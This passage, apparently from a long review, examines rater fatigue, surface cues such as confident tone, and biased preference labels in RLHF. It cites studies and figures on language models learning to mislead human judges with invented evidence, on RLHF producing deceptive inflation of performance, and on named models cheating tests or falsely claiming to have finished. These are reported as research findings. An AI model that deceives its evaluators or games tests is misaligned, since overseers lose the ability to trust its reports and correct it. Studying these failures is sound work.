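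Hanson and colleagues' own experiment gives reason to doubt that shortening a long survey helps much. They randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a questionnaire of 182 or 274 questions, expected to take 35 or 50 minutes. The shorter one had a slightly higher response rate (38% against 34%), but the answers were about equally good. Of the 121 questions that both groups received, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short version and 3.4 in the long one. The final section of both versions included 21 questions about personal values, and people varied their answers to these just as much in the longer version.

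These results are compatible. Quality may fall mostly in the first half hour, in which case shortening a session from 50 minutes to 35 would prevent little of the decline. Hanson and colleagues also paid everyone €5 in advance and another €10 or €25 on completion, which may have kept people trying. Neither version was short, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a ten-minute session would compare with a fifty-minute one.

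### Learning to answer "no"

Many surveys use *filter questions*, such as whether someone bought clothes last month, and ask for details only if the answer is yes. After a few of these, people can work out that "no" shortens the interview. Survey researchers call the resulting false answers *motivated misreporting*.

To detect whether people falsely answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions, researchers compare two formats. In one, questions about the details come immediately after each "yes", while in the other, all the filter questions come first, before people know that a "yes" leads to more questions. People usually say yes more often in the second format. That alone doesn't prove that they give false answers in the first, because a series of yes-or-no questions might also encourage people to agree with everything.

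*Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) linked a telephone survey to administrative records. Answers were more accurate when the filter questions were asked together. The study found stronger evidence that respondents answered "no" to avoid follow-up questions than that they tended to answer "yes" regardless of content, though the avoidance did not always occur.

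In an earlier experiment, *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011), the gap between the formats grew as people answered more filter questions, and it was larger when the follow-up questions were harder. But asking the filter questions together did not make the answers measurably more accurate, and it left more of the follow-up questions unanswered.

A labeling screen creates the same incentive if ticking "contains a factual error" opens a box that requires the rater to identify and correct the error. Raters would learn to report fewer errors, and the reward model would underestimate how common errors are. This bias would favor bad answers and grow over the session. Beck's raters, who corrected fewer labels when they had to supply the right value, may have been responding to this incentive. A developer could ask raters to check a whole batch for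 errors first and collect the details afterward, or require a short explanation for "no error" too. Checking in batches means reading some answers twice, and requiring explanations slows down every item.

### Practice in choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people make the same kind of choice many times, such as between two train journeys with different prices and travel times. Researchers can estimate choice sensitivity, the factor λ, at each point in the sequence. Sensitivity should rise with practice and fall with fatigue.

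In 1994, the transport researchers Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly reported that people's choices became noisier as they worked through a survey. In 2005, Sebastián Caussade and colleagues found that choices became more consistent over about the first nine or ten and less consistent after that. But when Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Daly examined several surveys in 2012, they found no clear decline in consistency in any of them. These experiments usually ask for no more than about twenty choices, so they are better evidence about a rater's first half hour than about a full day. They suggest that developers should give raters some practice comparisons and leave those out of the training data.

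### What happens to raters

The labeling studies mostly concern judgments of single items. Beck and colleagues found that raters became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as they completed more of them. The decline was statistically significant, but as Eckman and colleagues note, the experiment couldn't show which mechanism caused it, so it isn't proof of fatigue.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, examines three data sets and finds that one item can affect how raters judge the next. Giving an item a label could make raters more or less likely to repeat it on the next item, and a poor item could raise or lower the following score. Raters who expect "yes" and "no" to alternate may avoid repeating a label even when it fits. These effects don't average out if every rater sees the items in the same order, because the same preceding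 item then affects everyone's judgment.

The order of two questions about one item can also affect the answers. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, but in 39.3% when they had already judged whether the tweet was offensive. In Kern and colleagues' own later experiment, the gap was 1.4 points, so an order effect found in one project may not be the same size in the next.

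#### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest decline in quality. Three students who were native Setswana speakers judged the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This means two raters gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last.

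The raters also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two of the three raters. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot, which is plausible, but longer runs can also result from a change in the mix of labels. If labels occur in random order with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the average run length is

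1 / (1 − Σp_i²).

The final data set was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run of the same label would be 1.6 tweets even if the raters were fully attentive. With no positive tweets and an even split between negative and neutral, the average would be 2. A rater who began calling more neutral tweets negative could therefore produce longer runs through drift alone, and most disagreements were between those two labels.

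The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three raters judged a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. Delay may not have caused the disagreement, since the long delays came mainly in the later batches, when the students also had assignments and tests. The 0.98 is also odd, because three people working separately would seldom stay within a minute of one another for 901 tweets. They could not see each other's labels on the screen, but they may have been sitting together and talking.

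The raters' speed explained little of the decline in agreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their pace had leveled off. A developer who checked only for rushed work would have missed the decline.

#### Two researchers and a phrase

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found much less change. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them, and each unknowingly judged 80 early items a second time. The first gave the same label 76% of the time, and changed three items to "annoying" and four from it. The second gave the same label 84% of the time, and changed two items to "annoying" and none from it.

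With so few changes, the test could have missed a lot of drift. The first rater found about 9% of the uses annoying, and a rise to 13% during the session would still be compatible with the repeats. The repeats also fell within the same batch as the originals, so they couldn't detect a change between batches, and there may have been one. On papers from 2026, the second rater labeled 5.6% of the uses "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. That rater labeled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each.

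Three students and two researchers are too few to establish how raters in general behave. The second study at least shows that people can misjudge their own drift, since the first rater felt increasingly annoyed although the overall rate hardly changed.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also describe an effect that would *raise* the rate of "harmful" labels. In experiments published in 2018, David Levari and colleagues found that people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer, including milder cases they would once have left out. Warnings and payments did not prevent this. If a model starts giving fewer harmful answers, raters may begin to flag milder ones, and the developer will underestimate the improvement.

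Comparisons probably offer some protection from drift. A rater who becomes equally harsh toward both answers will still make the same choice, because only the gap between them matters. But fatigue can make the rater less sensitive to that gap. A previous comparison can also draw attention to one quality. For example, a rater who has just caught a medical error may be more likely to look for one in the next comparison.

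### Do hard items tire people faster?

There is little direct evidence that hard questions wear people out, though it seems obvious that they would. The filter experiment comes closest, since people avoided follow-up questions more when those were harder. That shows that people dislike hard questions, but they could dislike them without being worn out by them.

The Setswana study offers weak evidence against the idea. Agreement declined at the same pace on tweets that software clearly identified as Setswana and on those it classified as more likely to be in another language. Disagreement was only slightly higher on longer tweets than on short ones. But a native speaker may find a tweet easy even when software can't identify its language, and even long tweets are short compared with a typical AI answer.

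A better experiment would randomly assign raters to an hour of easy comparisons or an hour of hard ones, then give everyone the same final set. If hard comparisons are more tiring, the raters who started with them should do worse on that set. The final set should include both easy and hard pairs, because tired raters may still judge the easy ones well. None of the labeling studies above did this, and none followed raters through a long session of comparing AI answers.

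### Shorter sessions and divided work

Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution when the items are hard, although the survey evidence doesn't identify a safe length. However, if they spread the work over more days, raters' standards may change between sessions. Starting each session with a few reference examples could reduce that risk. Breaks within a session might help for the same reason as shorter sessions, but the studies above did not test them.

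Survey researchers have tried two ways of dividing a questionnaire. Hanson and colleagues describe a 2017 European study that gave each person only some of the questions, and response rates stayed about the same. Another study split a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts, and fewer people completed both parts than completed the single long version. Neither result shows whether the answers improved.

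Items are easy to divide among raters, since no single rater has to judge them all. Dividing the criteria requires more reading, because if one rater judges accuracy and another judges warmth, both have to read the entire answer. The extra reading may be worthwhile for long technical answers, where each rater could concentrate on one difficult judgment.

Repeating some questions without telling raters can help detect drift, as long as some of the repeats come on a later day. The developer also needs questions with known answers to tell whether a change was an improvement.

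### What random order can and can't fix

Suppose raters flag 30% of equally harmful posts at the start of a session and 20% at the end, with a steady decline in between. If everyone sees the posts in the same order, the first post will appear more harmful than the last. If each rater sees a different random order, they will flag each post about 25% of the time. Random order makes the comparison between posts fair on average, but the overall rate is still five points below the 30% that fresh raters would flag.

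With only three labels per post, some posts will by chance appear late in all three raters' sessions. In this example, that typically moves a post's expected rate by about 1.7 points, which is small compared with the random error from having only three votes.

Random order helps less if fatigue affects hard comparisons more than easy ones. If accuracy fell steadily over a session from 95% to 93% on easy comparisons and from 75% to 60% on hard ones, shuffling would give averages of 94% and 67.5%. Fatigue would lower average accuracy by 7.5 points on the hard comparisons and only 1 point on the easy ones, even though both kinds were spread evenly through the session.

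Shuffling also conflicts with *active learning*, in which an algorithm uses the labels collected so far to choose whichever item would improve the model most, so the order can't be random. Many such algorithms favor items that the model predicts with low confidence, and a rater could face one difficult case after another. Eckman and colleagues know of no research that accounts for both how much an item would improve the model and how the order of items affects raters.

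One compromise would be to let the algorithm choose a batch of several hundred items and then shuffle it separately for each rater. Each batch should also include some items drawn at random from the full collection. Without them, a change in the labels between batches could mean either that the raters had changed or that the algorithm had begun choosing different items.

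## Judging by what is easy to see

In the case of the dying father, raters who can't spot the medical error in Answer B judge it by its detail and confident tone instead. A *surface cue* is a visible feature, such as length, tone, formatting or agreement with the rater's own view, that a rater judges by when quality is hard to check.

A satisficing rater could have found the error with more effort, but a diligent rater without medical training can read both answers twice and still have only the cues to judge by.

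Following a cue such as confidence is often sensible. Suppose confident answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60%. When a rater compares one of each and only one is right, the confident answer is the right one 73% of the time. Agreement with the rater's own view is useful in the same way if the rater is usually right about the subject. But a rater who follows confidence makes systematic mistakes, because in the other 27% of cases they always choose the confident answer over the correct one. The cue also stops being useful if a model learns to sound sure about everything, because confidence then no longer goes with correctness.

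### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone affects which errors raters notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. Others asked for technical language or for short, simple words. One group of raters then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

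| Style of answer | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. These figures exclude refusals, which were common in the cautious style. The researchers appear, from their percentages, to have checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the rise in errors they found, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The drop in errors reported by raters is firmer evidence. Technical language had little effect on how many errors raters reported.

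It is less clear whether these raters could have found the errors they missed. They were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Raters probably missed some errors because they settled for a check that seemed good enough.

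In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for another request. Raters should have called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. They did this even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular qualities. A rater who likes B's frankness may therefore also rate B as more accurate.

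Factual errors also had little effect on overall scores. When one group of raters marked errors and another scored the same answers from 1 to 5, refusals lowered the scores most and factual errors much less. Assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), though people may also see good answers as more assertive.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on an imperfect measure of quality. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. In another task, ten students with programming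 experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests.

The time limits applied to the people who judged the results, not to the feedback used in training. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on earlier human judgments made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two easy tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

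| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, earlier judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Laziness doesn't explain the result, since people earned more for correct judgments, used their full three minutes on the passage questions before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote.

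*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the earlier paper's training. The reward models were not given the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. It could therefore learn to sound right even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

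Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy was near chance. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read long documents either. But the original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice.

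The critics did not repeat the human study, which still matters because it found that people who are trying hard approve more wrong answers when the arguments are more polished. The training result is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because it shows what can happen when nothing in the reward depends on the truth. Feedback on the hardest questions may fit that description, but most feedback does not.

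### Length, formatting and flattery

More recent studies suggest that people rely on surface cues less than reward models do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data set used to train several leading reward models. When only one answer had a structure such as a bulleted list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Structure can help a reader, so not all of the preference for it is a mistake.

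To isolate each cue, researchers had an AI rewrite ordinary answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. More of a cue made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (an average correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model more likely to (+0.36). People chose the flattering version about half the time, whereas AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

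These pairs were mostly easy to judge. One question asked about the health benefits of exercise, and padding is easy to spot in an answer to it. A rater comparing two explanations of a rare illness can't easily tell padding from necessary detail. The flattery test is also limited because the AI flattered an imaginary user rather than the raters. People may respond differently when an AI praises their own opinions, as could happen to users of Chatbot Arena.

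*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that length had a limited influence on which answers people chose, as did positive sentiment and politeness. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for reward models from cases in which people chose an answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. People evidently don't always prefer the longer answer, but researchers still think reward models need this test.

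Reward models also penalize honest doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred wrong answers stated plainly to the same wrong answers stated with doubt. If Answer B had included a warning that it might be wrong about the father's illness, it would have been more honest but would probably have received a lower reward.

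None of these studies varied question complexity and measured how much more people relied on cues as it increased. People probably would rely on them more, since a rater who can't check the substance has little else to use. But the small effects in ordinary preference data come from a mixture of easy and hard comparisons, so they neither confirm nor rule out a large effect on the hard ones.

### Where the remaining errors gather

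Training on approval could make surface cues a bigger problem over time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* about plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Much of that research requires judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how far a test result applies to a more capable model. Training rewards whatever reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

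Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

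The model has improved, and reviewers miss fewer errors than before, but they now catch 18% of the errors instead of half. If they find nine errors and assume they still catch half, they will conclude that there are 18 when there are 50.

The number of missed errors would rise only if training also created subtle errors, for example by teaching the model to guess confidently instead of saying "I don't know". Training did create such errors in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the model invented evidence, but that training gave the model little chance to be right.

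The argument assumes that reviewers keep missing the same kinds of error. If they missed errors at random, no kind would be more likely than another to escape notice and accumulate. The difference between assertive and cautious answers in the study by Hosking and colleagues supports this assumption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that fatigue could make the problem worse. Tired people approve fluent plans without studying them, and training on those approvals would favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. This prediction is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

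Human approval must also account for a large part of the training, as it may when models are trained to give advice or draw research conclusions. The evidence so far is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from early 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. If training had already moved most errors out of sight, we would expect fewer easily caught ones.

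Human-written research has the same weakness to some degree, since scientists also write for reviewers. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light traveled through an "aether" without good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that the pressure to win approval is stronger in AI-written research. That is probably true, since a model can have many thousands of attempts graded in training, far more than the number of reviews a scientist receives in a career. Most scientists also want to know whether they are right, whatever the reviewers think.

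It is less clear whether AI agents' or human authors' errors are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. But human authors often share their reviewers' blind spots, which could make human errors harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two.

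In one part of a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters reported factual errors in 8.3% of human-written texts and in 4.2 to 6.9% of texts written by four models. Either the people made more errors or the models' errors were harder to see. We can't tell which, because the researchers' own checks didn't include the human-written texts.

Scientists often correct errors in later work. Bowkis and colleagues worry that such corrections will come too late for AI safety, because a mistaken verdict that a system is safe could lead a developer to release it before anyone finds the mistake.

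### Experts, time and sources

Expert raters are the most direct remedy for errors that others can't see. A doctor, for example, would notice the medical error in Answer B. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers found about five times as many factual errors as the raters did in ordinary answers and eleven times as many in assertive ones. But the researchers may also have worked more slowly and cared more about the result, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Experts also miss errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers still approved nearly half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training.

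Surveys have no close counterpart to this remedy, because a pollster who replaced the public with experts would no longer be measuring public opinion. Developers face a similar problem when a question mixes facts with values. Doctors should judge B's medical claims, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else whether the father should hear the prognosis.

More time should help raters who have something to check and haven't finished checking it. If people had been given fifteen minutes with the passage instead of three, they would probably have caught many of the wrong answers they approved, although Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Survey interviewers can likewise help people remember things they know by slowing down and encouraging them to think, but this doesn't help with facts people never learned.

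Access to sources addresses that problem, and surveys use similar methods. Interviewers ask people to find their payslips before answering questions about income, and organizers of deliberative polls give briefing materials to a sample of the public before asking for their opinions. In the repeated training by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose well above chance only when the model and its reward model had access to the full passage, which suggests that access can matter a lot. People might not benefit as much, because they have to choose to read the sources.

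Telling raters that they *may* look things up is not enough. Hosking and colleagues gave their raters that instruction, and the raters still reported few errors. A developer could require raters to quote a source for each important claim and pay them for the time it takes. The developer could also plant errors to see whether raters are checking, a method Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who supervise AI agents.

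### Correcting for length and style

Developers can also leave the labels alone and adjust the reward. The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty of size λ = 0, 4 or 8 (λ here is unrelated to choice sensitivity). The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that surface cues such as length and confidence are correlated with one another and with quality, so when training can no longer raise the reward by making answers longer, it does so by making them more confident.

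Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting bias in reward models, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They recommend optimizing a model for the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of its answers together.

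Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favored long answers to math problems, whereas several newer ones penalized them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. They reduced the biases about length and expressed doubt by removing the corresponding patterns from the reward models' internal calculations, but the bias toward flattery was hard to remove this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the padded or flattering answer was marked as worse. This modestly reduced the share of cases in which reward models disagreed with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

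A model in training adapts to corrections, so developers have to check again after each one. Pollsters who subtract the known effect of a question's wording usually don't have to check again, because respondents don't adapt to the correction. Even a perfect adjustment for length and tone would only stop the reward model from favoring Answer B for its confident style. Somebody would still have to check B's medical claims to find the error.

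## How uneven errors distort the learned reward

The Bradley-Terry formula converts every split among raters into a gap between rewards by the same rule, whether the answers were nearly equal or just hard to compare. Adding choice sensitivity to the formula shows when that rule fails:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ(r_A − r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards raters would assign with all the time and information they needed, and λ is lower for more complex comparisons.

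Suppose an easy pair and a complex pair each have a true gap of 2. If λ is 1 on the easy pair, 88% of raters (σ(2)) choose the better answer. If λ is 0.25 on the complex pair, only 62% (σ(0.5)) do. A developer who assumes that λ is always 1 will fit a gap of 2 to the easy pair and 0.5 to the complex one. Collecting more labels won't correct the second estimate, because these raters do choose the better answer 62% of the time.

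This would matter much less if λ were 0.25 on every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that all the gaps would then shrink to a quarter of their size and the answers would stay in the same order. The main drawback would be that developers need more labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulated this kind of equal noise. Doubling the noise halves every gap, so raters who label a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. The paper's method for repairing faulty rewards worked about as well with 10% more noise but did worse when the noise doubled.

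### When the learned reward has the wrong sign

Uneven sensitivity does more damage, because a model in training can trade one quality for another. Let warmth be easy to see (λ = 1) and medical accuracy hard to see (λ = 0.25), with one unit of each equally valuable. From pairs that differ only in warmth, the reward model learns that a unit of warmth is worth 1. From pairs that differ only in accuracy, it learns that a unit of accuracy is worth 0.25. Now the language model finds a way to add 1 unit of warmth at the cost of 2 units of accuracy:

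- True change: 1 − 2 = −1
- Learned change: 1 − (0.25 × 2) = +0.5

Training will reinforce this change although it makes the answers worse. It will reinforce any change that loses less than 4 units of accuracy for each unit of warmth gained, but only changes that lose less than 1 unit improve the answers.

Direct comparisons of the old and new answers might correct the error or reinforce it. If the difficulty only makes raters less consistent, a small majority will still choose the old answer, which pulls the reward in the right direction. But if raters give accuracy a quarter of its proper weight in these comparisons too, 62% of them will choose the new, worse answer.

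In the 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan describe unreliable feedback as a major reason reward models overvalue length and agreement with the user and undervalue factual correctness. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues studied raters who see only part of what an AI system does. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that deceptively inflates its performance, goes to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both.

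Uneven sensitivity also favors answers that are a little better in every respect over answers with larger strengths and some weaknesses. *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2001) analyzed choices among three to seven products with three or seven attributes each. Accuracy depended on how hard the trade-offs were, but not significantly on the number of products or attributes. A consistently better product therefore gets what the paper calls a "double bonus", because it is more attractive and people also recognize its advantage more reliably. A reward model trained on such choices would attribute both effects to quality. The study used the choices themselves to estimate what people wanted, so its measure of accuracy is only as good as that estimate.

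### The best answer in second place

A reward model can rank answers wrongly even when a majority picks the better answer in every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. X might be an expert's dense explanation, which is hard to compare with Y or Z.

| Pair | True gap | λ | Raters who choose the better answer |
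|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Y and Z | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, so the reward model ranks Y first. No set of rewards fits all three percentages. The first and last rows imply that X leads Y by 0.4 and Y leads Z by 2, so X should lead Z by 2.4 and win 92% of the time. X wins only 60% of the time, so the best fit lowers its reward below Y's.

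The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects. If raters compared Y with Z less than half as often as they compared each of the other pairs, the same percentages would put X first.

The paper looks for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This misfit is small and could have other causes, since the votes combine many voters and kinds of request. The excess appeared largest for coding requests, where checking an answer takes a lot of work, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Math requests showed no excess.

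A test like this would also miss the error in the warmth and accuracy example. Raters who give accuracy a quarter of its proper weight in every comparison are consistent, so some set of rewards fits their votes exactly, even though those rewards undervalue accuracy.

### Random errors and shared ones

So far, difficulty has only made raters less sensitive to quality. Raters can also lean toward one answer regardless of its quality, perhaps because it sounds confident, or because they judge harm leniently, as the less consistent raters in PluriHarms did. A second term represents the lean:

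P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ(r_A − r_B) + η).

When η is negative, raters lean toward B. Suppose A is better by 2 and B's confident tone sets η at −0.9. On an easy comparison with λ = 1, this lean lowers the share of raters who choose A from 88% to 75%. On a complex one with λ = 0.25, the same lean lowers it from 62% to 40%, so most raters choose the worse answer.

Adding raters has opposite effects in these situations. The table shows how often the majority is right when raters judge independently.

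| Each rater is right | 3 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of the time (easy, no lean) | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 62% of the time (complex, no lean) | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% of the time (complex, shared lean) | 35% | 15% | 2% |

If labelers have no systematic bias toward one answer, collecting more labels eventually identifies the better one, but complex questions require more of them. According to a formula in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the minimum number of labels needed to identify the better answer with a given reliability is about 12 times as high for the complex pair as for the easy one. Even with the extra labels, the fitted reward gap between the two answers remains too small.

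When raters share a lean toward the worse answer, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even if they never talk to one another. A reward model is trained on the split between raters instead of the majority verdict, but if only 40% choose the better answer, the worse one still gets a reward about 0.4 higher. If the lean depends on a feature such as confidence and adds the same amount to the score wherever that feature appears, the Bradley-Terry model can fit it perfectly and will include it in the learned reward.

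Training can then amplify the error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as relying too heavily on the first number mentioned. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on their labels answered correctly only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training, even though about a quarter of the labels favored the correct answer. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whichever answer has the higher reward, so a three-to-one preference in the labels led the model to choose the biased answer almost every time.

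### A third of the labels flipped

Most evidence that training tolerates noisy labels concerns random errors spread evenly across comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The model scored pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new requests and checked how the large model scored that answer.

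The gain in quality grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, as √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The researchers then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of them. The trend held, but the curve fitted slightly less well. For the smallest model, it explained 95% of the variation, down from 99%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out.

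The experiment used the kind of noise that the fitted formula assumes. With λ at 1 for every pair, the flips fell mainly on pairs with nearly equal scores, and the better answer was always more likely to be preferred. Closeness was the only thing that made a pair hard, and the labels had no shared lean toward one kind of answer. The result therefore doesn't show that training can tolerate uneven sensitivity or a shared lean. The fit also describes the curve's shape and not its height, so noisy labels could have lowered the quality at every value of M without changing the trend. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

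### Can a better noise model solve the problem?

If uneven sensitivity distorts the learned reward, developers could try to estimate λ instead of fixing it at 1. This works when the estimate is right. A developer who knows that λ is 0.25 on the complex pair can divide the fitted gap of 0.5 by 0.25 to recover the true gap of 2.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a common approach gives each rater their own sensitivity. But a single number per rater can't describe someone who judges tone well and medicine badly. Some newer models let sensitivity vary with the type of request or the rater's characteristics. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling what raters believe the AI system did, so that developers can interpret a mistaken judgment using the mistaken belief behind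 it.

All of these models need information from outside the choices. Suppose 62% of raters choose A. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | A's true lead | λ | Lean toward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A is much worse, but looks better | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |

In each row, multiplying the lead by λ and adding the lean gives 0.5. Any set of true rewards and sensitivities can reproduce the votes exactly if it is paired with the right leans, so *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* concludes that more choices can't show which set is correct. A developer who is sure there is no lean can tell from the votes which answer is better, but not by how much.

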